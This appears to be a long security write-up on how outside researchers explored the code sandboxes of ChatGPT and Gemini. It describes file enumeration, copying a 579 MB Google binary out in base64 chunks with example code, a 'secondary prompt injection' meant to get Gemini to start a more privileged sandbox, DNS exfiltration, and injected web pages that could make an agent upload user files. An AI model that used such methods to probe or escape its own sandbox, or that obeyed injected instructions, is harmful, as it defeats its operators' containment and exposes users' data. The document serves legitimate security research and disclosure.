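Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists another archive, whose creator asked ChatGPT to find everything that doesn't normally come with Linux. The code that built the archive names `/opt/terminal-server`, `/opt/novnc` and `/opt/entrypoint`, among other locations. noVNC is a program for controlling a computer's desktop through a web browser, so the folder name hints, but doesn't confirm, that ChatGPT gained a way to use graphical programs.

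Willison's tests on 26 January 2026 are better evidence of what the sandbox could do, because he had ChatGPT try each feature. ChatGPT ran short programs in JavaScript, Ruby, Perl, PHP, Go, Java, Swift, Kotlin, C and C++, but Rust was not available. It could also run Bash commands directly, whereas before it had to write Python to run them.

Some of this had been possible before, but less conveniently. Willison had run JavaScript and PHP in 2023 by uploading the programs needed to run them. In a 2025 discussion of *Reverse Engineering OpenAI Code Execution to make it run C and JavaScript*, he recalled having ChatGPT write extensions in C for the database program SQLite, compile them and load them into Python. In 2026, the sandbox came with the languages installed, so an ordinary user could ask ChatGPT to write a Java program and test it.

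Package installation was a bigger change. In 2024 the sandbox could not connect to any machine that the explorer tried. In 2026 it could download packages, though it still had no general outbound access. Willison asked ChatGPT to investigate how this worked, and its report pointed to an internal OpenAI server, `applied-caas-gateway1.internal.api.openai.org`. Environment variables configured `pip` and `npm`, the usual installers for Python and JavaScript packages, to use this server instead of the public internet. *What we learned today about this ChatGPT “container” environment* (Willison, 2026) summarizes the arrangement as selected package sources inside an otherwise blocked network.

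The variables included a username, `reader`, and a password, which Willison redacts in his post. The installers run inside the sandbox and need some way to log in, so OpenAI could hardly keep the password from the user. How much the exposure matters depends on what else the account can access.

ChatGPT wrote the report itself, so some caution is sensible. The main claim has good support because the installers did work. In one test, `npm` added 41 packages in two seconds. Other variables referred to sources for Rust packages and Docker images, although neither Rust nor Docker was in the sandbox. Willison suggested these might be a sign of future features. They might equally be settings OpenAI copied from a larger system. One variable was set to `NETWORK=caas_packages_only`, which fits the behavior he saw but doesn't show how OpenAI enforced the restriction.

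The `container.download` tool let the model fetch files from the web, which Python code in the sandbox still couldn't do by itself.

OpenAI had not documented these features, so Willison could say only that they had arrived in the previous few months. He found that by August ordinary chats were blocking package installation again.

### Main paths and processes

The dates below show when explorers reported each item. OpenAI may have added it earlier or removed it since.

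| Path, process or tool | What it is | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| `/mnt/data` | Folder for uploads and results | *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, May 2023; Figueroa, November 2024; Willison, January 2026 |
| `/home/sandbox/README` | OpenAI's note that users may view and change files | *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, June 2024 |
| `/home/sandbox/.openai_internal/` | Source code of the web application | *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, June 2024; Figueroa, November 2024; Park, 2025 |
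| `tini` | First process in the container | *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, June 2024 |
| `uvicorn`, on port 8080 | Server that runs the web application | *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, June 2024; Park, 2025 |
| `ipykernel_launcher` | Jupyter (IPython) kernels that run the user's Python | *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*, June 2024; Park, 2025 |
| `/home/oai/skills` | Instructions for particular types of task | SourcePulse, about December 2025 |
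| `/opt/terminal-server`, `/opt/novnc` | Probably terminal and desktop access, judging by the names | Ecosyste.ms, about December 2025 |
| `PIP_INDEX_URL`, `NPM_CONFIG_REGISTRY` | Settings that send package requests to OpenAI's internal server | Willison, January 2026 |
| `container.download` | Tool that saves a file from the web into the sandbox | Willison, January 2026 |

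## What did explorers find inside Gemini's sandbox?

Gemini's sandbox contained much less than ChatGPT's. Most of it was one very large program that Google had built to run users' Python. In August 2024, two bug hunters copied that program out and analyzed it. Google had already approved some of its contents for public viewing, but it also contained definitions of internal messages that Google treats as highly confidential. The explorers didn't escape the sandbox or reach another user's data.

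### Reading a disk through charts

Rehberger began exploring in November 2023, when Google still called the chatbot Bard and had just added charts. He explains on Embrace The Red that his first problem was getting results out, because Bard often omitted the output of `print()`, Python's command for displaying text. Charts appeared more reliably, so he had matplotlib draw the text as a picture. For example, he used `os.listdir("/")` to get the names of everything in the top folder, then passed them to a short function that wrote them on an empty chart with the axes turned off. Another function broke long results into lines of about 140 characters so that they fit.

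Rehberger added instructions such as "do not comment anything out" to keep Bard from changing his code. Bard could alter the code that drew the words in a picture, but couldn't easily alter the words once the picture was finished.

He later found that plain English worked too. He asked Bard to plot the names of all the files in a folder as a list without axes. Asking for a plot fairly reliably made Bard run code, probably because Google had built the feature largely for charts. It also made Bard more likely to show the results as ordinary text.

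The listings show a very bare machine. The `/etc` folder, where Linux keeps its settings, had four files, while an ordinary installation has a hundred or more. The only font listed was Google's own. A folder called `/usr/grte/v5` held the basic libraries that programs use to open files, look up names and so on. One was `libnss_borg.so.2`, and Borg is Google's internal system for assigning programs to machines in its data centers. While ChatGPT's sandbox was a standard Debian system with OpenAI's software added, Bard's looked more like the minimum that one Google program needed to run.

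Rehberger didn't know what "grte" stood for. Carta, one of the two bug hunters, later expanded GRTE as Google Runtime Environment.

In November 2023, Rehberger found `py_interpreter` in the `/bin` folder. It was gone when he repeated his tests for the blog post, and he thought the folder `/usr/bin/entry`, which contained a file named `entry_point`, had replaced it. The folder for temporary files, `/tmp`, also had a copy of some matplotlib files under the path `google3/third_party/py/matplotlib`. Google3 is Google's internal code repository.

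Bard's sandbox could do less than ChatGPT's, where Rehberger had installed the programming language Go and done "quite complex things". He guessed that Google had designed Bard's for calculations and charts. Google now also offers more flexible sandboxes to software developers. *Environments in managed agents*, its documentation for a 2026 service, gives an example of an agent installing pandas and matplotlib. A developer can later reuse the same sandbox with its files and packages. This is a separate product, so it doesn't show that the Gemini chat sandbox can now do the same.

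### An invitation from Google

The most detailed exploration took place in Las Vegas in August 2024, at one of Google's live hacking competitions, called bugSWAT. Google (2025) reports that 16 bug hunters attended, including Roni Carta, known as Lupin, and Justin Gardner, known as Rhynorater. Both had also attended Google's event for AI products the year before.

*We hacked Google’s A.I Gemini and leaked its source code* (Carta, 2025) describes how Google gave the researchers early access to a preview of the next Gemini update, with detailed documentation, and wanted them to test the new features as an attacker would. Their work won the event's Most Valuable Hacker award. Gardner and Carta discussed the win on 15 August in Critical Thinking - Bug Bounty Podcast's *0xLupin & Takeaways from Google's Las Vegas BugSwat* (2024), but the written account did not appear until 27 March 2025.

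Carta and Gardner could ask Google's security team questions because it worked with them during the event, whereas the people who explored ChatGPT's sandbox had to guess at much of what they saw. Carta and Gardner's account is therefore better informed, but some of its explanations come from Google, and outsiders can't check those by looking in the sandbox.

The researchers started by asking Gemini to "run hello world in python3". Gemini wrote the code, and a "Run in Sandbox" button appeared on the page. They found they could replace Gemini's code with any code they liked before running it.

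The researchers decided not to try to escape the sandbox. Google protected it with gVisor and other layers, the researchers knew of nobody who had broken out, and Google offered a $100,000 reward for doing so. Someone on Google's security team suggested instead that they get a shell, a program that accepts typed commands, inside the sandbox and look for data that shouldn't be there. They couldn't get one, because the sandbox would run only a version of Python that Google had compiled itself. But this version included the `os` library, which can list folders and check files, so they used it to write their own listing program.

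For each item, the program printed:

- whether it was a file or a folder
- whether they could read it and write to it
- its size and full path

When the program reached a folder, it ran itself again on everything inside. It also caught errors, so one forbidden folder wouldn't stop the whole listing. The researchers ran it on `/usr` and found `/usr/bin/entry/entry_point`, the same file that Rehberger had listed. The file was 579 MB, which is very large for a program meant to run short pieces of Python.

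### Copying out 579 MB

Carta and Gardner first tried to convert the whole file to base64 and print it, but the sandbox froze and then timed out. They then tried to send data to an outside computer through ordinary network connections, web requests and DNS, the system that looks up the addresses of websites, but every attempt failed. DNS was worth trying because some networks block web requests but still allow DNS lookups, which can carry data in the name being looked up.

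They could still print text, so they printed the file in pieces. Python's `seek()` function moves to a chosen position in a file, and the program can start reading from there. A program like this one would print any piece they wanted:

```python
import base64

PIECE = 10_000 * 1024   # bytes in each piece
n = 0                   # 0 for the first piece, 1 for the second...

with open("/usr/bin/entry/entry_point", "rb") as f:
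    f.seek(n * PIECE)
    print(base64.b64encode(f.read(PIECE)).decode())
```

Carta describes the pieces as 10 MB each, but his published code reads 10,000 × 1,024 bytes, or 10,240,000. His listing program also measured sizes in multiples of 1,024, so 579 MB was 579 × 1,024 × 1,024, or about 607.1 million bytes. Dividing that by the piece size gives 59.3, so the researchers would have needed 60 pieces, with the last one shorter than the rest.

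Base64 encodes every three bytes as four characters, so a full piece became about 13.7 million characters and the whole file became about 810 million, about 202 million more than the original's byte count.

The safe way to reassemble the pieces was to decode each one separately and then join the bytes. Each full piece held 10,240,000 bytes, which is not a multiple of three, so base64 added two equals signs at the end as padding. Joining the text before decoding it could cause an error or lose everything after the first piece.

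Because running the code 60 times by hand would have been tedious, the researchers used Caido, a program that sits between a browser and a website and records what passes between them. Caido captured the request that Gemini's page sent to run code in the sandbox, and its Automate feature could then resend it many times with small changes, such as a new starting position. Carta notes that the process took several hours, though the article makes it look simple. At three in the morning, he was asleep on his keyboard while Gardner copied out the file.

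The language model could not alter the output because the researchers ran their own code directly. The rebuilt file also opened as a real program containing source code.

### Inside the program

They used three standard tools to understand the file. The first, `file`, identifies a file's type. It identified this one as a 64-bit program for x86-64 processors that relied on a loader in `/usr/grte/v5/lib64`. Rehberger's listing of Bard includes a loader with the same name in the same folder.

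They next used `strings`, which prints the readable text in a compiled program. The output contained many references to google3, along with internal file paths and fragments of code, but it was hard to tell from these fragments whether they had found anything important.

The researchers found much more with Binwalk, which looks for patterns that mark the beginning of known file formats, such as compressed archives, and extracts whatever it recognizes. It recovered a tree of folders from `entry_point`, including one named `google3` that contained Python source code.

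One of the Python files was dated 1 January 1980, the earliest date the ZIP format can store, so Google had probably packed the source code into a ZIP archive and attached it to the program. This would also explain the matplotlib files in Bard's `/tmp` folder, since a program packed this way may need to unpack some of its files before using them.

The most relevant folder was `assistant`, which contained 22 files. Their names give a fair idea of how Google had divided the work:

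| File or folder | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| `py_interpreter.py` | Runs the user's Python |
| `format_exception.py` | Prepares error messages |
| `matplotlib_post_processor.py`, `charts_json_writer.py` | Prepare charts for display |
| `sandbox_rpc.py`, `async_sandbox_rpc.py` | Send requests out of the sandbox and receive the replies |
| `tool_use` | Helps code use services such as Google Flights |

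The first file has the same name as the `py_interpreter` that disappeared from Bard, so Google may have moved the old program into the new one, though the name alone doesn't prove it.

According to a comment in `py_interpreter.py`, a random-looking 32-character string was there to detect attempts to dump the script. Google could have checked the sandbox's output for this string and blocked any reply containing it, but Carta doesn't mention such a block. A simple check would have missed the string anyway, because base64 encoding changes its characters.

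Google's security team had explicitly approved this Python code for public exposure well before launch, but Carta and Gardner thought at first that Google meant to keep it secret. The detection string was left over from an earlier precaution. The article's title still refers to leaked source code, which later caused a quarrel.

The code was also not Gemini itself. It only ran Python, prepared charts and passed requests to other Google services.

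### How code in the sandbox reaches Google services

The failed network tests had left a puzzle. If the sandbox couldn't connect to anything, how could Gemini's code look up a flight?

The source code showed that Google had left connections open between the sandbox and a program outside it. Code in the sandbox could use these connections through file descriptors, which can refer to connections between programs as well as to files on a disk. It could write a request to one descriptor and read the reply from another, without using the network.

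Both sides have to agree on what the messages look like, which is the purpose of a proto file. It defines the structure of a message in Google's Protocol Buffers format. Here is an invented example:

```proto
message FlightSearch {
  string origin = 1;
  string destination = 2;
}
```

To save space, the message contains the numbers 1 and 2 instead of the words "origin" and "destination". Someone without the message's definition can tell that field 1 contains "YYZ", the code for Toronto's main airport, but has to guess what the field means. With the definition, they can read the message and write new ones.

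The source code that Carta quotes includes a function called `run_tool`. A search for flights from Toronto to New York would go roughly like this:

1. Python code in the sandbox calls `run_tool` with the name of the flights tool, the operation to perform and the details of the search.
2. The function packs these into a Protocol Buffers message and writes it to a file descriptor.
3. A program outside the sandbox reads the message. Google treats the request as untrusted and filters it.
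4. If Google allows the request, the flights service does the search.
5. The reply comes back through another descriptor, and `run_tool` hands it to the Python code. If there is no usable reply, the function returns an empty one.

The article gives inconsistent numbers for these descriptors. Carta writes that requests went to descriptor 5 and replies came from 7, but the code he quotes sends requests to 4 and reads replies from 3. A comment in the code describes 3 and 4 as "legacy behavior", used when no other connections have been chosen, so both versions could be right if Google's newer software chose 5 and 7. Carta may also have made a mistake.

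Google had used a similar design for years. Security Explorations' *Google Vulnerability Research Grant* (2018) describes the sandbox for Java programs in App Engine, Google's service for hosting web applications. An older version of that sandbox also used descriptors 3 and 4, but divided the work differently. Programs used descriptor 3 to access files and descriptor 4 to send requests to services such as mail, image processing and search.

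Using the definitions in `entry_point`, Carta and Gardner wrote their own messages and called Google's tools directly. Anyone can already ask Gemini to search for flights, so sending the same request from Python only gives the user exact control over it. That control would matter if a tool mishandled unusual values, or if the sandbox could reach a tool that Google didn't intend users to control.

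### The search for a more privileged sandbox

Carta and Gardner noticed that some sandboxes could use more Google services than others, depending on what had started them. When they pressed the button to run Python in the web page, the services didn't respond. When Gemini started a sandbox to help answer a question, it could give that sandbox the tools it needed.

Google's team had shown the researchers a paper on ReAct, a method in which a language model switches between reasoning and taking actions, and told them that Gemini was based on it. In Carta's account, when a user asks for the earliest flight from Toronto to New York, Gemini first works out what the user wants and makes a plan. It then writes Python that uses the flights tool, starts a sandbox with access to that tool, runs the code and uses the result in its answer.

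This suggested to the researchers that if they could get their own text into the planning step, Gemini might start a sandbox with extra tools and run their code in it. Carta calls this a "secondary prompt injection", although their tests involved no third party.

They tested the idea with help from Google's security team, and it occasionally seemed to work. The same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time because a language model's output is partly random. The temperature setting controls how random the output is, and the seed setting is the starting point for generating the random numbers.

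When the attempt worked, they could reach Google's services through two more file descriptors. Carta writes that every sandbox had these descriptors, but that a program was listening at the other end only when Gemini had started the sandbox for its own use. Opening them from the ordinary Python page was therefore not enough.

The evidence for a more privileged sandbox is fairly weak. Carta writes only that they reached what "appeared to be" one, gives no success rate, and doesn't publish the prompts. Still, Google's team took part in the tests, and a difference in available tools fits what the source code shows about how requests leave the sandbox.

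They hoped to use the extra access to escape the sandbox. They had found a message handler, code that responds to one type of request, that looked as though it might read files on Google's internal machines. If code in the sandbox could call this handler, they might be able to read data outside the sandbox, and they thought Google would give such an escape the highest priority.

The attack was too unreliable for the researchers to settle the question themselves, so they asked Google to investigate. Google's team found that the handler wasn't available through the sandbox's RPC connection and could only be called from outside. The attack would therefore have failed even if the researchers had gotten the more privileged sandbox every time.

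Carta still thinks the idea has potential. Code can repeat an action exactly, while a chatbot may interpret the same sentence differently each time. Code can also combine several tools in ways that are hard to describe in a prompt. For example, a short program could search for flights on 30 dates, compare the prices and use the cheapest date in a request to another service. An attacker might also use code to change a tool's output before Gemini reads it.

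These advantages are plausible, but they mostly help an attacker who already has access to something useful. Google's filters still apply to every tool request. Carta and Gardner did not demonstrate an attack that got past them.

### The definitions Google hadn't meant to include

Carta also thought running code might uncover hidden information in the sandbox. This was right, and the information was in the file they already had.

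The researchers saved the output of `strings` and searched it for "Dogfood". Google uses this word for testing unreleased products on its own staff, so it is a good search term for internal material. The search led them to parts of proto files that were not supposed to be public.

One of these was `classification.proto`, from a folder for privacy and data governance. It describes the categories that Google uses to classify user data. As an invented example, such a file might define one category for email addresses and another for locations, without including anyone's actual email address or location. Carta states that the file contained no user data. It referred to internal documents, which were not in the sandbox. He doesn't show the file's contents, for what he calls legal reasons.

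They then searched for proto files with "security" in their paths. The article lists 16 of them, with names such as:

- `authenticator.proto` and `end_user_credentials.proto`
- `principal.proto`, where "principal" is the usual security term for the person or program making a request
- `permission.proto` and `data_access_token_scope.proto`
- `justification.proto`, which presumably describes the reason someone gives for needing access

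Judging by their names, these files define the messages Google's systems use to decide who is making a request and what they may do. As part of this process, programs in Google's data centers receive certificates that prove their identity, and they check each other's certificates before they communicate, according to Google (2017). Google's production systems were making around ten billion RPCs per second at the time, so software has to do the checking, and all of it has to use the same message formats.

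A credential definition shows what information a credential contains, but it doesn't give anyone access. Carta doesn't report finding any passwords, keys or certificates. He also confirmed that the program contained data from `authenticator.proto`. For most of the other files, the article gives only a path, which shows that the program referred to the file but not how much of its content the program contained.

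Google had reviewed and approved the sandbox's contents. The security protos were there because an automated build step added these definitions whenever it detected that a program might need them to enforce Google's internal rules. The sandbox program didn't need them.

Even a careful review of the source code could miss files that the build system adds later. To catch them, someone would have to inspect the finished program, as Carta and Gardner did. Their search was simple once they had the program, so Google could have run a similar one before release.

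### Similar files from App Engine

Outsiders had extracted Google's proto files from a sandbox before. In 2018 Ezequiel Pereira, an 18-year-old student from Uruguay, investigated App Engine and found a way to reach internal Google services. A public copy of his code, *Google App Engine*, includes a folder that, according to its README, holds all the Protocol Buffer definitions extracted from the service. A large collection of Google's internal message definitions was therefore public years before the Gemini event.

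Security Explorations, a security research company, had found such files in App Engine too. In 2014, one archive in the Java sandbox contained 542 definitions. Google was told that the archive revealed too much, but by October 2018 it contained 1,032. Security Explorations extracted another 271 from the program that started the sandbox, up from 68 four years earlier. A newer version of the sandbox revealed far less, with 110 definitions in the equivalent archive.

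The company acknowledged that the information might have no immediate use, but warned that attackers could learn from it about Google's services, network addresses and methods of checking identity. Attackers who later broke into Google's network could also use the definitions to find particular systems and communicate with them.

Pereira's work shows how internal details can help. He had seen the name "stubby" in Google's error messages and recognized it as part of Google's RPC system. PortSwigger's *Top-tier payout for Google App Engine flaw* describes how he used another bug to enter Google's test environments, where he could call stubby. It returned a list of internal services, but he found no call he considered dangerous. He then noticed `app_config_service` among the details of the program that started his application. This service could change an application's settings, and Google treated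 access to it as equivalent to running code on its systems. Google paid him $36,337 and fixed the problem.

Knowing the names of these services was useful to Pereira because he had also found a way to send them requests. Carta and Gardner had the definitions but couldn't reach the handler that interested them most, so the Gemini leak is much less serious than Pereira's discovery, even though Google considered the files confidential.

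The earlier disclosures also mean that less of the Gemini leak was new, but it's unclear how much less. The README for Pereira's collection doesn't list the individual files, so it doesn't show whether `classification.proto` or the 16 security protos were among them. Google could also have changed any of the definitions in the six years between the two discoveries.

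## What do the findings show about how the sandboxes are isolated?

Researchers can list a sandbox's files fairly easily, but working out what confines the sandbox is harder, because a program inside has to rely on the surrounding software for information about the machine it is on. The developers of that software can make it report whatever they choose.

OpenAI, Google or people who worked on the sandboxes have confirmed some parts of the design. Other parts have strong support because several observations fit one explanation and fit the alternatives badly. The remaining parts of the design are guesswork.

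### The kernel

The best clue to ChatGPT's kernel comes from `uname -a`, a command that prints details of the system it runs on. OpenAI's bug bounty rules, as Willison quotes them, give an example of the output from inside the sandbox:

| Field | Output | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel name | `Linux` | The type of kernel |
| Host name | `9d23de67-3784-48f6-b935-4d224ed8f555` | The machine's name, which OpenAI's software probably generated for one container |
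| Release | `4.4.0` | The kernel's version number |
| Version | `#1 SMP Sun Jan 10 15:06:54 PST 2016` | The build number, support for several processors, and the time of the build |
| Hardware | `x86_64`, three times | The types of machine, processor and platform |
| Operating system | `GNU/Linux` | The wider system around the kernel |

From this output, the sandbox appears to run a badly outdated kernel. Linux 4.4 did come out on the date shown. *Linux 4.4* (Torvalds, 2016), the official record of the release, has a time five minutes and 22 seconds before the one in the output. A kernel from that day would lack years of security fixes, including the one for Dirty COW, a flaw made public in October 2016 that let ordinary users take full control of a Linux machine.

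But the date is fixed text in gVisor. The file that sets it, gVisor's *version* (2026), contains the same build number, date and time. A comment in gVisor's *version.go* (2018) describes such values as the "application-visible system version". When a program requests the kernel version, gVisor returns this text without querying the host's kernel, so the date doesn't show how old the host's kernel is.

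A real machine is very unlikely to produce the same line, because somebody would have had to build its kernel at that exact second. Linux distributors also usually add a suffix to the release number, such as "-generic" or "-azure". ChatGPT's sandbox appeared to run on Microsoft's Azure cloud, yet its release number had no suffix.

A commenter on *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter* posted the same version and date in 2023, so OpenAI's example may be about as old. The example prints the hardware type three times, as `uname -a` does on Ubuntu. Debian normally prints it once, so OpenAI probably copied the line before it moved the sandbox from Ubuntu to Debian.

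OpenAI has confirmed that this output comes from inside the sandbox, but the rules that Willison quotes don't name gVisor. The evidence that ChatGPT uses gVisor is therefore strong, but its use isn't officially confirmed. Other software could copy the text, though there is no obvious reason for it to. The use of gVisor is also consistent with Park's conclusion that OpenAI used Docker and Kubernetes, two common tools for running containers, because gVisor works with both, according to gVisor (2025).

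The old version number has confused people elsewhere. In a gVisor feature request, *Update kernel version reported by uname -r*, thundergolfer (2024) asked about raising the number after a user thought a service was running a kernel from 2016. The developers had last changed it about six years earlier. Another commenter's program warned that it might hang on kernels older than 5.5.0. A gVisor contributor replied that the warning was probably about a Linux bug, and that "gVisor isn't Linux". Changing the number would not change how gVisor behaved.

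By May 2026, gVisor's developers had raised the reported kernel release to `4.19.0-gvisor`. Some newer libraries fail to load if the reported version is too low, with a misleading error that the file doesn't exist. The 2016 date remains, but a real Linux 4.19 kernel couldn't have that date because 4.19 came out in October 2018. Explorers who look only for "4.4.0" will miss newer copies of gVisor.

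Gemini's isolation method is easier to identify because a Google engineer who works on the sandbox has said publicly that it uses gVisor. Carta, who had help from Google's security team, says the same.

### The file system and the life of a session

The engineer also said that Google restores the sandbox from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of a running system's memory and files. Google can start Python and load the libraries it needs once, save a checkpoint, and resume from it whenever a user runs code. This is faster than starting from nothing, and every session begins in the same state.

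Outsiders could look for signs of a checkpoint by running `hash("budget")` in two new sandboxes. The result depends on a random number that Python generates when it starts, so two separately started copies of Python normally give different results. If the results matched, both sandboxes probably resumed from the same saved process, although a fixed setting could have the same effect.

Gemini's file system is copy-on-write, according to the engineer. All the sandboxes can read one original set of files, and when a program changes a file, the system stores the change separately for that sandbox. This way, 1,000 sandboxes can share one copy of the 579 MB program that Carta and Gardner extracted, whereas separate copies would take up about 579 GB.

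Carta's program listed files and marked the ones it could write to. With copy-on-write, a change to one of these files should affect only that user's sandbox, so the marks don't necessarily mean that a user could tamper with Google's software.

Nobody at OpenAI has described ChatGPT's file system in the same detail. The explorer who stopped the sandbox's web server in 2024 got the original files back after the restart, which strongly suggests that OpenAI keeps a clean copy somewhere the user can't change. It's unclear whether OpenAI uses copy-on-write or a saved checkpoint.

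In the comments on *Jailbreaking GPT-4's code interpreter*, someone who had helped build the feature explained that when simultaneous chats shared a disk in 2023, the rest of their running state was still separate.

Park found that ChatGPT started a sandbox only when a request needed one, for example to run code or handle an upload. The sandbox reset at the end of the session. OpenAI's developer documentation gives a 20-minute limit on inactivity, but this may not apply to ChatGPT. It is unclear how long a Gemini sandbox lasts.

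### The user account

The `sandbox` account, which OpenAI's bounty rules confirm, was not a reliable indication of how strong the isolation was. Someone who helped build the feature wrote that neither the Python interpreter nor the model was meant to be a security boundary, so the real boundary had to be outside both.

The user accounts in ChatGPT's sandbox seem to have changed by January 2026. A folder in one of Willison's screenshots belongs to `root`, the administrator account, and the folder above it belongs to `oai`. A new folder normally belongs to the account that created it, so ChatGPT probably ran at least some commands as `root`.

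Root's powers depend on where the account is. If the sandbox still uses gVisor, root can change the files and processes that gVisor presents to it, but an attacker would still need to get through gVisor to control the host. Running as root does give an attacker more access inside the sandbox, because root can usually edit files that an ordinary account can only read.

None of the published explorations identifies the account that runs Python in Gemini.

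### The network

OpenAI has confirmed that it blocked outbound access from the original sandbox. The feature's builder gave this as an example of a limit meant to stop users from "doing bad things to other people".

The block on general internet access almost certainly operates outside the sandbox. Users could change files, install programs and write their own networking code, but none of this got them past the block. In August 2026 Willison attributed the block in ordinary chats to a proxy, a computer that handles requests on behalf of others and can refuse them. The setting `NETWORK=caas_packages_only`, which he had found in January, was probably a label for a rule that OpenAI enforced elsewhere. If so, editing the setting would not have removed the block.

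A failed connection shows only that one route is closed. In June 2024, DNS lookups did not work in ChatGPT's sandbox, according to *Secrets of the ChatGPT Linux system*. They later became available, and Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes using them to send data out while direct connections still failed. OpenAI finished fixing the leak on 20 February 2026.

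The internal package server was another route across the boundary. eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim’s AI Session* reports that OpenAI later shut down one such server after researchers found that it connected containers from different accounts. My guess is that the shutdown may be why ordinary chats stopped installing packages.

For Gemini, Carta and Gardner's failed attempts to connect are strong evidence that the sandbox had no ordinary outbound access in August 2024.

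### Why the checks belong outside

A security check is only useful if it runs somewhere the user's code can't change it. If Google had put its checks in the sandbox's own Python code, for example by making the `run_tool` function refuse to call certain services, a user could edit that function or bypass it by writing a message directly to the file descriptor. Carta and Gardner did write their own messages.

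Google treats all code in the sandbox as untrusted, and a program outside the sandbox filters every tool call. Such a filter could check that the requested tool exists, that the session may use it, and that the values make sense. It would allow a search for flights from Toronto to New York, but should reject even a correctly formatted request to read a file on one of Google's internal machines.

This also explains how Google can use the same sandbox, as the engineer said it does, for both data analysis and extensions, which connect Gemini to services such as Google Flights. According to Carta, every sandbox has the file descriptors for the extensions, but they work only when a program outside the sandbox is listening. The extra privilege comes from that program, so a user can't gain it by copying or editing files in the sandbox.

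Filtering may not separate a user's requests from those caused by a prompt injection. For example, if an extension can search a user's email, a request to find messages about a bank account looks the same in both cases. The outside program can check that the session has permission to search, but it may have no way to check whether the user wanted the search.

ChatGPT can call a tool named `container.download` to fetch web files that ordinary code in the sandbox can't reach. This strongly suggests that the tool runs outside the sandbox, where it can also check the address. Willison also tested `web.run`, a separate tool for opening web pages. It accepted a short address that ChatGPT had composed, but a filter blocked a longer one that contained earlier messages from the chat. The tool therefore didn't ban all addresses that ChatGPT composed, so its safety depended partly on how well the filter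 recognized private data.

Messages coming out of the sandbox need checking too. Park suggests that an attacker could make OpenAI's web application send malicious replies by tampering with the Python modules it loads. He doesn't demonstrate such an attack, but his recommendation to check every reply against the expected format is sensible. Outsiders can't see how thoroughly OpenAI checks replies.

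### The two designs compared

The table compares ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode with the Gemini sandbox that Carta and Gardner explored in August 2024. Google may have changed the sandbox's design since then.

| Question | ChatGPT | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| What can run? | Python and, by January 2026, Bash and ten more languages | A version of Python that Google compiled itself |
| What can an uploaded program do? | Run if it suits the system, change files, and continue in the background | Python code can run and read files, but a separate compiled program probably can't start |
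| Is there outbound access? | User code has no general access. An internal package server worked in January 2026 but no longer seemed to by August | Every attempt failed |
| How does the sandbox use outside tools? | The model calls tools that run outside and can put files in the sandbox | Python sends RPCs through file descriptors, and a program outside filters them |
| What persists? | Files last for the session, and each new chat starts fresh | Probably nothing, since each sandbox starts from a checkpoint |

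ChatGPT gives users something close to a normal computer and relies heavily on the boundary around it. This makes the feature more useful but also gives an attacker more tools for testing that boundary. Gemini's smaller sandbox removes some of those tools, but the protection is only partial. When Carta and Gardner couldn't get a shell, they could still write a file-listing program in Python.

Gemini's weak point is different because code in its sandbox can sometimes send requests directly to Google services. A mistake in the filter outside the sandbox could therefore matter a lot. A flaw in ChatGPT's charting code, for example, would give an attacker fewer services to reach.

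### Internet access in ChatGPT Work

OpenAI's original design assumed that code in the sandbox should not reach the internet, but code in ChatGPT Work can. On 27 July 2026, Willison noted that switching the mobile app from Chat to Work gave him a container with internet access. A month later he reported that Work could copy software projects from GitHub, install the packages they needed, and use them to communicate with websites.

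Anthropic's similar feature for Claude was much stricter than Work's default settings. Willison found that its list of approved sites covered little more than GitHub and the main sources of Python and JavaScript packages. Even a list this short may let data out if an approved site accepts uploads.

The change also weakens the defense against prompt injection. If a web page contained instructions for Work to upload a user's spreadsheet, the default settings would not block the upload, so the model or another safeguard would have to stop it.

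OpenAI seems to have added some separation elsewhere. Shlok (2026), in *Unpacking ChatGPT Work*, explored the product with help from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and found that the web browser runs on a separate service. The agent can click and type in the browser but can't see the saved login details. Full transcripts of earlier conversations and the user's main file library are also kept off the machine, and the agent can reach them only through dedicated tools.

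The division between tasks is weaker. Processes in one Work session appear to be separate from those in another, and Willison couldn't connect from one session to a web server running in another. But the sessions share a disk. According to Shlok, the agent doesn't browse other tasks' folders on its own, though it can find and change files there when a user tells it to. Only the agent's default behavior therefore protects those files, and a prompt injection might override it.

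Shlok describes Work's machines as isolated microVMs, which are small virtual machines with their own kernels. This would differ from a container that uses gVisor alone. His account is an outside reconstruction, so it is unconfirmed, but it is a good reason not to apply the old `uname` evidence to Work. Work in the desktop app can also run directly on the user's computer, and a file listing made there would not be evidence about OpenAI's sandbox.

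In the same article, Shlok reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, confirmed plans to merge Chat and Work by the end of 2026. The merger could give many more people a sandbox with internet access, depending on which default OpenAI chooses.

### What explorers can't see from inside

Researchers can check the `uname` output against gVisor's public source code, but they have nothing similar to compare against for most questions about the host. A program in the sandbox can't read the host's real kernel version, check whether the host has the latest security fixes, or list the other defenses around gVisor. `uname` could print the same line even if OpenAI put the whole container inside a virtual machine.

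The lack of a published escape is some evidence that the boundary is strong, but many explorers never tested it. Carta and Gardner decided not to try, and most people who explored ChatGPT were looking at files and features. Google's $100,000 reward gives skilled attackers a reason to try, so the fact that apparently nobody has claimed it is stronger evidence than the lack of reports from casual users. Somebody could still have found an escape and kept it secret.

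Monitoring is also mostly invisible to users, who can't tell from a successful command whether it triggered an alert. The person who helped build ChatGPT's feature said in 2023 that OpenAI responded when it saw excessive abuse, so OpenAI was watching at least some activity. Carta and Gardner's experience is especially hard to interpret, because Google had invited them to attack Gemini and might have ignored behavior it would normally investigate.

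Explorers also can't tell who else is using the same physical machine. A blogger called pncnmnp found that ChatGPT's container reported 56 processors but only 4 GB of memory. Someone who appeared to be a former OpenAI engineer explained that it shared the processors with other containers. A user might notice the sharing if a calculation suddenly slowed down, but couldn't tell whether the other containers belonged to strangers, OpenAI, or the user's own other chats.

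## Has data ever leaked out of a sandbox or between sandboxes?

Yes, researchers have moved data across several of the boundaries around ChatGPT's sandbox without breaking into the host machine. Files have passed from one custom GPT to another, from a GPT's builder to its users, and from a chat to an outside server. In 2026 one research team passed a user's Gmail data from one ChatGPT account to another. The researchers played both attacker and victim in all of these tests except two studies that extracted files from other people's public GPTs.

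### Custom GPTs that shared one container

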